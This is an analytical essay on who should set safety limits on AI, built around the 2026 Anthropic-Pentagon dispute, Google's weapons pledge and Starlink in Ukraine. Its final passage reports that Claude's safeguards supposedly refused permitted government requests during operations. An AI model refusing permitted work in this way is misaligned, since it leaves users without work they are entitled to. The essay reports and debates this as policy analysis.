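# Who should set safety limits on AI: negotiation, state authority and military use

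## The question, the parties and the ways a limit can be set

A safety limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about how a company may build an AI model or what a customer may do with it. Companies set some limits themselves, negotiate others with customers, and accept others because a government requires them. People disagree about who should have the final say, and in February 2026 a specific dispute arose over whether a supplier may forbid an army from using its model in two ways.

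The supplier was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The customer was the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025). The two uses were mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon wanted a contract term allowing "any lawful use", with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), and the government then moved to cut the company off.

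Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in either use, in posts that appear in Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. Amodei granted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it may pick other contractors. The two sides still disagreed about whether a company may attach conditions to what it sells to the state, and about what the state may do to a company that refuses to remove them.

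These disputes usually involve the same parties. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments both regulate these companies and buy from them, which gives them a conflict of interest when they decide what a buyer may do. Legislatures and courts can overrule developers and government departments, but they usually act late. Other people are affected but take no part in the talks, such as soldiers who must rely on a system, civilians near a target, and residents whose records might be searched.

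### Development limits and use limits

A development limit governs how a company trains, tests, secures or releases a model, while a use limit governs what a customer may do with the finished model. Harris and Cho describe a development limit in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 partners because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The two exceptions in the Pentagon talks were use limits.

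An argument for state control of AI development does not necessarily justify state control of its use. One such argument is that a public body should write the rules because a badly tested model can hurt people who never bought it, while its developer profits from haste. This argument depends on the developer's conflict of interest. In military use, the state has the conflict of interest, because it is the customer and gains from a looser rule. By the same reasoning, an outside body should check the state.

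The inference also fails in the other direction. If no private firm should hold a veto over military operations because an elected government answers for the use of force, nothing follows about how a company should train a model for hospitals and banks. A person can consistently support both strict public rules on development and a supplier's right to refuse military work, or oppose both. Linking the two questions requires a further premise, such as that a democratic government is entitled to the final word on every question of public safety, which may be true but needs its own argument.

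In practice, the two kinds of limit can overlap. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Anthropic restricted the two uses both in its contract terms and through safeguards built into Claude. Such safeguards restrict use, but the company adds them during development. A customer who demands their removal is therefore asking for a say in how the company builds the model, even if the customer cares only about use.

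### Five ways to fix a limit

A limit may come from a company's own policy, a contract, a code that companies and public authorities draft together, a statute or treaty, or compulsion by the executive branch.

| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, at will | The company, and outsiders as far as it lets them | For a customer, loss of service; for the company itself, mostly criticism |
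| Contract | Both parties together; either one when the term ends | The parties, and a court if one of them sues | Termination or damages |
| Jointly drafted code | The drafters, with public approval | A public regulator, if a law gives it the power | Whatever penalties the underlying law provides |
| Statute or treaty | The legislature, or the states that joined the treaty | Regulators and courts; for a treaty, mainly the other states | Fines, court orders or prosecution; for a treaty, often only diplomatic pressure |
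| Executive compulsion | The president or a department, within existing legal powers | Courts and the legislature, usually afterwards | Exclusion from public business, or penalties under the statute invoked |

A company's usage policy is its published list of permitted and forbidden uses. The company can write or withdraw it quickly. Government departments have similar policies. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before deployment, but Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the directive is internal policy and isn't backed by statute. The Pentagon can therefore rewrite it.

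Neither side can alter a contract alone, which makes contractual limits look firmer, but contracts expire and buyers change their minds. Rosen recounts that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025. The following January, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that called for an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts within 180 days. Such a clause leaves the limit to the law, so whoever can amend or interpret the law can change the limit. This matters where the law has few restrictions. Amodei's example is that the government may already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

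A jointly drafted code is a form of co-regulation, in which the regulated companies help write the detail and the state enforces it. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) uses the term slightly more broadly, for any joint rule-making by public and private actors. It distinguishes co-regulation from self-regulation, which private actors (sometimes with non-legislative public bodies) carry out without political intervention, and from regulated self-regulation, in which private actors make the rules within a legislative framework. These forms are easy to confuse because a voluntary code and an enforceable one can contain the same sentences.

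Executive compulsion includes agency actions as well as executive orders. An agency may restrict exports or issue a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products on national-security grounds. It can impose and reverse such measures quickly. Harris and Cho report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, then lifted the requirement eighteen days later. Not every executive order is compulsory, and one that President Trump signed the same month set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models.

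### What it means to negotiate as equals

People who want companies and governments to settle limits "as equals" may mean that both should have equal legal standing, so that each may refuse, or that both should have comparable outside options, so that each would fare about as well as the other if the talks failed. *European Governance* (Börzel, 2007), a study of how the European Union makes decisions, describes negotiation as a relation in which the parties are formally equal, so that none is subject to another's will, although their bargaining power may differ. A tenant and a large landlord, for example, have the same standing in contract law but seldom have comparable alternatives. When one party is a state, even equal standing is conditional, because the state keeps the power to impose a decision and is only refraining from using it.

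Bargaining theory makes the idea of an outside option precise. It is what a party gets if the negotiation fails. On the simplest account each side receives, in the words of teaching slides from the business school AGSM, its "outside option plus half of what's left". If an agreement is worth *T* in total and the parties' outside options are *a* and *b*, the party with *a* receives

*a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*) / 2.

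The formula is a special case of the solution in Nash, *The Bargaining Problem*, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains compared with having no agreement. If the parties can transfer value freely between them, that product is greatest when their gains are equal.

In an invented example, a buyer and a supplier can create 10 units of value by agreeing, and each would get 4 elsewhere. The surplus from agreeing is 2, which they split equally, so each ends with 5. The buyer then credibly threatens to ruin the supplier's other business if talks fail, which cuts what the supplier would get elsewhere to 0. The surplus rises to 6, so the buyer gets 4 + 3 = 7 and the supplier gets 0 + 3 = 3. The threat shifts 2 units from the supplier to the buyer even though the buyer never carries it out.

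However, carrying out a threat usually hurts the player who makes it as well as its target, and *Brinkmanship*, a chapter of the textbook *Games of Strategy*, includes this in its account of a threat. If ruining the supplier would hurt the buyer by 2, the buyer's outside option falls to 2, the surplus becomes 8, and the buyer gets 6 and the supplier 4. In general, the split moves by half the difference between the harm to the target and the harm to the threatener. A threat that would hurt both sides by 4 leaves the division at 5 and 5 but makes failure much worse for both. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory to situations involving threats.

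The small size of some government contracts relative to a company's revenue helps explain why governments do not rely only on withholding them. Anthropic's Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million, which is under 1.5 per cent of the $14 billion annual rate of revenue that the company reported in February 2026, according to Harris and Cho. A buyer who wants to weaken such a company's outside option has to affect its business with other customers.

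Using the formula this way is open to a technical objection. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) complained that economists had often "naively" treated outside options as the payoffs from disagreement. Their strategic analysis predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would leave to take it, and their experiment favoured that prediction. In the invented case, two equally patient parties who earn nothing while they talk would split the 10 evenly. Each would get 5, which is more than the supplier's outside option of 4, so cutting that option to 0 would change nothing. Whether a threat works may therefore depend on whether it hurts during the talks or only after someone walks out.

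The formula also leaves out rights. It doesn't distinguish between a customer who threatens to shop elsewhere and a racketeer who threatens to burn down the shop, because both worsen the shopkeeper's fallback. It also omits harm to third parties, as when two negotiators split their 10 evenly while bystanders lose 50. And it assumes every number is known, but in February 2026 neither side could be sure which threats the courts would allow.

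### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists have studied the related question of why private parties agree to rules that cost them money. Scharpf (1994), in *Games Real Actors Could Play*, examined negotiations within an existing structure, either a hierarchical organisation or a network of cooperating actors. The "shadow of hierarchy" is what a higher authority contributes to such negotiations even when it stays out of them. According to *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (Börzel, 2012), state actors cast this shadow when they credibly threaten to make and enforce binding rules themselves if private actors will not cooperate.

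On her account, the threat persuades firms to accept a voluntary agreement they would otherwise find too expensive, and discourages them from going back on it afterwards. Business associations can rarely discourage this themselves, because they have few means of punishing their members. Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that firms respond according to how likely they think legislation is. In the invented example, suppose both sides see an even chance that the buyer will carry out the threat that costs it 2. The expected outside options are then 3 and 2, and the split is 5.5 to 4.5, about halfway back to equality.

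Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, tested the idea on environmental self-regulation by European industry and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. In the plastics industry, Héritier and Lehmkuhl report, no public authority supervised implementation, and self-regulation was ineffective. The paper industry had no such supervision either, but market incentives made self-regulation effective there. The European Commission had also weakened its own threat, because its environment department preferred legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation. Two industries are a small sample, but they suggest that a threat which ends when companies sign an agreement will achieve little beyond getting them to sign.

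Börzel argues that cooperation needs a "medium" shadow, because a state that is too weak cannot threaten and one that is too strong has no reason to negotiate. Governments also often hand rule-making to companies because the companies know more, but this gap in knowledge makes the companies harder to control. Börzel and Risse (2010) reply to this whole line of thought in *Governance without a state*, arguing that other pressures can substitute for a strong state. Börzel's later paper lists some of these, including market pressure and the threat of outside intervention, but concludes that they too depend on a functioning state somewhere.

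The theory only partly fits the February dispute. In the standard case, the state is outside a private bargain and threatens legislation to make companies accept a limit. In February, the state was the buyer, and it threatened compulsion to make a company drop a limit. In both cases, the threat works through fear of a worse outcome. Such threats are usually justified as moving a private bargain towards the common good. That justification is harder to apply here because it assumes that the party making the threat does not profit from the result.

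### Four tests

Four tests apply to any limit, whoever sets it.

Legitimacy means that the party setting the limit has a recognised right to decide the matter for the people the limit binds or affects. An election can give a party this right. A contract can too, but only over the people who consented to it.

A party that sets a limit is accountable if someone else can demand reasons for its decision and penalize it if the decision is bad or self-serving. Börzel holds that public actors differ from firms in their accountability because their mandate obliges them to act in the public interest and exposes them to political and legal sanctions. She adds that they do not always act in the public interest.

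Knowledge is whether that party understands both what the model can do and the setting in which people will use it. A developer may know how often its model fails but nothing about the mission, while a general may well know the mission but not how often the model fails.

A limit is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and impose a consequence for it. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may have a valid contractual right but no way to learn that the customer has violated it.

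## Limits a company sets alone: Google's weapons pledge and Starlink in Ukraine

Google pledged in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons. The pledge was company policy, so Google was free to withdraw it, and did so in February 2025. In 2022 SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs, decided where Ukrainian forces could use Starlink, its satellite internet service. Starlink is not AI, but the case is relevant because SpaceX made these decisions during combat, when the people relying on the service had little time to find another.

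### Project Maven and the pledge of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon project that used AI, some of it developed by Google, to analyse footage from surveillance drones and help find targets. AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* reports that Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew her colleagues' attention to the project in an internal blog post, and that many of them feared the military would use the software to single out people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought the company would have "crossed a significant line" if it could do such work without dissent from its staff.

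In April 2018 employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Digital Trends reported more than 4,000 signatures. Some employees resigned in May, though accounts differ on how many. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports dozens, while *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) mentions only several. Technology workers also addressed a wider petition to IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together (Fortune, 2018). Petitioning all four made sense, because if only Google refused, the Pentagon could still hire the other three.

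Google gave way at the start of June, confirming that it would not renew the Maven contract. On 7 June Pichai published AI Principles that ruled out weapons and anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". They also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

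This wording may not have covered Maven itself. The principal purpose of software that labels objects in drone footage is arguably observation, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions lie between the label and the strike. Google kept the right to settle such questions. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that he did not specify how Google would be accountable for following them. A later edition of Google's *AI Principles* ended its list of excluded applications with a warning that the list "may evolve".

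In 2021, while the pledge was in force, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide Israel with data centres and cloud services. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has maintained that the work is not directed at sensitive military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), by contrast, describes Nimbus as a source of advanced AI tools for Israel's military and leading arms manufacturers. Whichever account is right, the terms Breese reports would prevent Google from cutting off Israel for breaking its rules, which is a supplier's usual remedy.

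### The removal of the weapons clause

Google deleted the whole list of excluded applications in February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported the deletion after comparing the page with earlier screenshots. In the revised *AI Principles*, Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It also promises to proceed where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

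Google's 2018 principles listed work it would turn down, so an outsider could have pointed to a missile-guidance contract as a breach. The 2025 principles cover how Google will carry out the work it accepts, and a weapons project could meet them if Google judged the benefits large enough. An outsider alleging a breach would now have to show that Google had weighed the benefits wrongly or supervised the work badly, with little access to evidence of either.

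Google's *Responsible AI*, a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the reasons for the change. One was that AI had become a general-purpose technology, which billions of people use and countless organisations build on. A supplier of such a technology cannot foresee every use. But the 2018 principles had allowed for this, since under them Google already had to consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. The gap in foresight is a better argument for a more precise weapons clause than for having none.

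The post also noted that the G7 countries and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks for safe AI that companies could look to as common standards. Google now bases its progress report on a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST. But a company that follows such a framework still has to decide which customers and uses to refuse.

The remaining reason, global competition, bears most directly on weapons. Hassabis and his co-author wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", held that democracies should lead it, and wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". If rival states arm themselves with AI regardless, a refusal by a company in a democracy weakens only the democracy's forces. Someone who accepts this can still object that a limit dropped when competition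 intensifies will be missing when the pressure to misuse the technology is greatest. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, but no one outside Google had a vote on it.

### Classified work and the staff protest of 2026

By December 2025 Google's Gemini models powered a chatbot on GenAI.mil, a platform open to all Pentagon personnel. In April 2026 Google amended an existing contract to put Gemini on classified networks as well. The amendment allowed its use for "any lawful government purpose" and gave Google no right of veto.

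Google still refused some military work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that the company withdrew in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The Next Web interpreted the two decisions as drawing a distinction between selling general access to a model and building a specific weapon, but doubted that the distinction meant much on a classified network. The withdrawal is evidence that a company can decline weapons work without a published rule. But the public learned of it two months later, from the press, so nobody outside Google could have relied on it.

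Opposition inside the company began before the classified deal. In late February, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, collected about 250 signatures from colleagues in a day or two for a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not sign, and nobody took up the proposal before Google signed.

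On 27 April employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The Next Web reported more than 580 signatures, while Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reported more than 600, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The employees argued that harmful uses might otherwise "occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". According to Quartz (2026), they also wanted Google to disclose its Pentagon contracts and create a standing ethics board that included employees. Google signed within hours. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to one anonymous researcher who spoke to Nolan. Futurism reported that more than 1,000 current and former employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a different letter earlier in the year. Some people may have signed both letters, so the totals cannot be added together.

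Even a thousand would be only a quarter of the 2018 total. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had learned from the earlier protest. The company closed many internal mailing lists and its social network for staff, which made organising harder. The anonymous researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

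Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018, when refusing lost it one contract. By April 2026 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI and Musk's company xAI had accepted them. Google's staff would therefore have had to threaten a greater loss to change its decision. Turner had partly anticipated this, judging that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but that ten people it could hardly replace might sway it.

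Several employees left. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that Turner resigned in June, as did a director who said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass". Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, left later in the summer, though Turner notes that no public information links Dean's departure to the deal. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts for compliance with its AI principles and acceptable use policies, according to a statement in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

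Liguori spoke to the press despite restrictions in her employment contract, and Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff. That reversal may matter more for oversight than the petitions did, because when a limit exists only as company policy, former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether the company follows it.

### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

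In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones, which depended on Starlink, to attack the Russian fleet off Crimea. In a biography of Musk published a year later, Walter Isaacson originally wrote that Musk decided during the operation to deny the drones coverage, and that they lost their signal and washed ashore "harmlessly" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk disputed this as soon as the story appeared. He said that SpaceX had never activated Starlink in the regions concerned and so had not deactivated anything. According to his account in another Fortune (2023) report, "government authorities" made an emergency request for coverage as far as the port of Sevastopol, and he refused because SpaceX would have become "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea when it did not. In a post that ABC 17 News reproduced,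 he wrote that Musk "now says" the policy was already in place without the Ukrainians' knowledge and that Musk "simply reaffirmed" it that night.

The Washington Post, which had printed an extract from the book, added a correction stating that Isaacson had "mischaracterized" the attempted attack and that Musk had already disabled coverage there, according to Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access*. "Already disabled" suggests that the area had once had service, while "never activated" suggests that it had not. The corrected version also relies on Musk's own account. Still, declining to extend a service is a lesser act than cutting it off during an attack, and no public evidence supports the original story over the correction. In either version, Musk personally decided whether a foreign navy could carry out an operation, and the Ukrainians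 learned where their coverage ended only when they reached that point.

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had told a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to recapture in the autumn of 2022 (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's *Reuters: Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that Ukrainian troops lost communications, surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery units had trouble aiming. The troops were trying to surround a Russian force near the town of Beryslav at the time.

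SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without identifying an error. Three anonymous sources described a specific order, so the report deserves more weight than a single leak would. If the report is correct, SpaceX switched off a service that soldiers were using. Musk's statement that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything" does not contradict the report, because he was talking about Crimea.

Google published its limit in advance, so the Pentagon had time to find other suppliers. Ukrainian commanders had no such warning of Musk's decisions. SpaceX also had more power to enforce a limit because it could turn off terminals at once, whereas Kirsch complained in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* that Google seems to have only "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon deploys its AI.

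### Whether a refusal prevents a use

A company's refusal prevents a use only while the customer lacks a substitute. When Google ended its part in Maven in 2018, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as a main supplier. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps military personnel identify potential targets, and it later incorporated Anthropic's Claude. Musk's refusal over Crimea stopped that attack because the drones were already on their way and had no other connection.

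The more companies can do a job, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse it. Suppose each company is as likely to refuse as to accept, and decides independently. If only one company can do the job, the chance that nobody does it is one in two. If five can, the chance is one in 32. Real companies watch one another, which can raise or lower these odds. Turner hoped that a refusal by Google would reinforce Anthropic's. Google accepted instead, and could defend its decision by pointing to the rivals that had accepted first.

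A company's refusal can have value even when it doesn't prevent the use. It can delay a project or raise its cost, though no one has published an estimate of how much Google's exit delayed Maven. It also spares employees from work they think is wrong, which many of the protesters cared about for its own sake. But a company that leaves loses its say in how the customer tests and supervises the system. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Maven, now questions whether the military's haste to deploy AI is compromising rigorous testing. It is far from clear, though, that Google would have slowed the Pentagon down by staying, particularly without a veto.

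### Whether a supplier's discretion endangers soldiers

The Kherson report is the best evidence that a company's decision can endanger people. Troops who lose communications and artillery support during an advance are in more danger, and they could not appeal to whoever made the decision. The Crimea episode supports a narrower conclusion. The drones carried no crew, and the attack failed because its planners were wrong about where the service worked. If SpaceX had told Ukraine where coverage ended, the Ukrainians could have planned around the limit without SpaceX changing its policy.

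Google put no soldier in a comparable position in 2018, because it let a contract run out rather than withdrawing a tool from units in the field. So the danger comes from limits that users don't know about, or that suppliers change after users have come to depend on the service. This is a good argument for requiring suppliers to state their limits before a sale and to give notice before withdrawing a service, but it doesn't show that they should have no limits.

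Musk's defenders can reply that he was protecting people too. Isaacson thought Musk was "probably" right to fear that the attack would start a major war, in which far more soldiers and civilians would have died. Nobody can test that judgment now. Even if it was sound, Musk had no mandate to make it for Ukraine or its allies, although he was apparently consulting Ukrainian and American officials at the time.

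Governments can reduce this discretion by paying for the service. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine but withheld the terms, citing operational security, so the public cannot tell whether SpaceX gave up control over coverage. That September, Musk said that Starlink should remain a civilian network and that the US government would own and control Starshield, a separate military network. Under that kind of arrangement, SpaceX could no longer decide alone where the service works. Ukraine could not decide either, because the Pentagon, as the customer, holds the contractual rights.

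## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the talks of early 2026

The Pentagon knew its supplier's limits from the start, unlike the Ukrainian commanders who relied on Starlink. The Pentagon did not challenge Anthropic's two restrictions for six months after signing the contract in July 2025. In early 2026 it demanded new terms, and Anthropic refused.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic has supplied the US military since June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). The July 2025 contract came a year later. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and in February 2026 it was still the only one on the Pentagon's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. Claude reached many military users through Palantir, as part of the Maven Smart System, so Anthropic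 often supplied one component of another company's product and saw little of what people did with it.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy memo that changed the terms of the talks (Department of War, 2026). He told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract by 8 July. Defense One (2026) interpreted this as removing any special standard for AI, so that a use need only meet the legal standard for military force in general.

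Two other passages of the memo affected how much a supplier could rely on the Pentagon's own caution. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He also ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and have authority to waive requirements not set by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was responsible for setting up the board and also led the Pentagon's side of the argument with Anthropic.

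The same month, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that they used Claude in the operation. Michael later said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether it involved Anthropic's AI, and that he had been shocked to discover how much the Pentagon depended on one company (Fortune (2026)). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Both statements can be true, because asking about an operation isn't objecting to it. Still, an official who had just discovered that he had no substitute for Claude might reasonably worry that Anthropic would question a future raid before it took place.

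### The ultimatum and the last offers

The two sides met on 24 February. By Amodei's account, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. The deadline was 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February, according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems and designate the company a supply-chain risk if Anthropic refused. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders.

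Each side describes the final drafts differently. Michael said the Pentagon had offered written acknowledgements of the federal laws and military policies that already restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that the offer came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave examples of the wording, including "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". When the interviewer said the Pentagon claimed to have agreed to both restrictions in principle, he answered that it had not conceded anything meaningful.

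The Pentagon could honestly say that it had put the restrictions in writing, and Anthropic that it had gained no protection, because acknowledging a law in a contract adds no restriction beyond the law itself. If Congress repealed the law, or the Pentagon rewrote its own policy, the acknowledgement would restrict nothing. Michael came close to conceding this when he told CBS News that the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing not to defend the country.

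The two sides also disagree about how much discretion Anthropic wanted. Michael told Pirate Wires that he had put one scenario after another to the company, and that it insisted on judging cases outside its terms itself and "maybe" making an exception. He objected that he could not foresee every exception for a department of three million people. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". If Michael's account is right, Anthropic's position was worse for the Pentagon than a flat ban, because a commander can plan around a ban more easily than around exceptions the supplier decides case by case. However, Michael was a party to the dispute and gave his account after the talks had failed.

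On 26 February Amodei rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks (O'Brien, 2026). Amodei also promised that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, the company would keep its models available until another supplier was in place.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out (Firstpost's *'Unprecedented'*). Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation on X. He also ordered that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (TechInformed). OpenAI struck its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

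Hegseth's order to contractors was broader than the formal designation that followed. Anthropic argued on 27 February that the statute he relied on covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so a contractor could keep using it for everything else. The letter of designation arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter had this narrower scope and that the two sides had held productive conversations in the preceding days. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post. In court, Anthropic defeated one designation in August and lost its challenge to another, under a different statute, in September.

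### What Anthropic refused and what it allowed

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei estimated that the company accepted 98 or 99 per cent of the uses the Pentagon wanted, including intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and did not object to the partially autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses. He thought democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, so he did not rule them out permanently.

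In November 2026, Michael claimed on CNBC that Anthropic's terms of service also barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the operational planning that Amodei listed in February, or with the use of Claude in Maven. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's standard terms for all customers, which need not match what it offered the Pentagon. In February, the Pentagon's public complaints were about the two exceptions.

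Amodei showed how broad the permitted uses were when he discussed a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children on 28 February, the first day of American operations. In an interview that Bloomberg published in June, Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part, Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*. But he said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". At the time, the Pentagon was investigating the strike and had not publicly claimed responsibility for it.

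US Central Command was using Maven, which included Claude and other AI tools, to generate "points of interest" and speed up its operations. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. That first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, though each may have had a longer review because many people work at once. Anthropic's limit required a person to make the decision but let the Pentagon determine how long they took and what they checked. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned Manson and Chang that faster targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the former director of Project Maven, worried that officers would use the time AI saved them to make more decisions rather than better ones.

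Amodei said he thought the principle that humans should decide had been "obeyed here", but he had just explained that Anthropic could not see how the military used its models, so he was relying on the customer's word. The limit on surveillance has a similar weakness, because without seeing how analysts use its model, a company can hardly tell whether they are examining a few suspects or a whole population. Amodei also did not say how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

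### The Pentagon's case

The president commands the armed forces because voters elected him, and Congress, also elected, writes the laws the military must follow. They answer to the public for lawful orders. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that withholds a capability does not answer to the public for what happens to soldiers who needed it. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

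In February the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks, so for some months it could not replace what Anthropic withheld. It was fair to call Anthropic's refusal a veto during that period, though declining to sell something isn't a veto when the buyer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had caused the problem by relying on one supplier, which Michael later called a mistake. A department can fix that problem by hiring a second supplier, without punishing the first.

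Michael also gave examples in which waiting for a person could lead to deaths. Breaking Defense (2026) reported one, a swarm of drones approaching a military base faster than people could react, along with his assurance that the Pentagon had long had rules on autonomy. In another, a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond, and an operator might be unable to identify the target by eye. According to The Republic, Michael thought an automatic response to the missile carried little risk because the interception would take place in space. These examples count against a ban on every weapon that engages targets by itself, because shooting down a missile endangers far fewer bystanders than attacking people on the ground. They support an exception for missile and drone defence, but not the removal of the limit on autonomous attacks against people, and they have no bearing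 on surveillance.

A further danger is that Claude's built-in safeguards can wrongly block a permitted request during an operation, when an officer has no time to appeal to the supplier. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court that upheld one of the designations cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests, though Anthropic later resolved them. On this argument, the limits could harm the Pentagon even if it never wanted either forbidden use.

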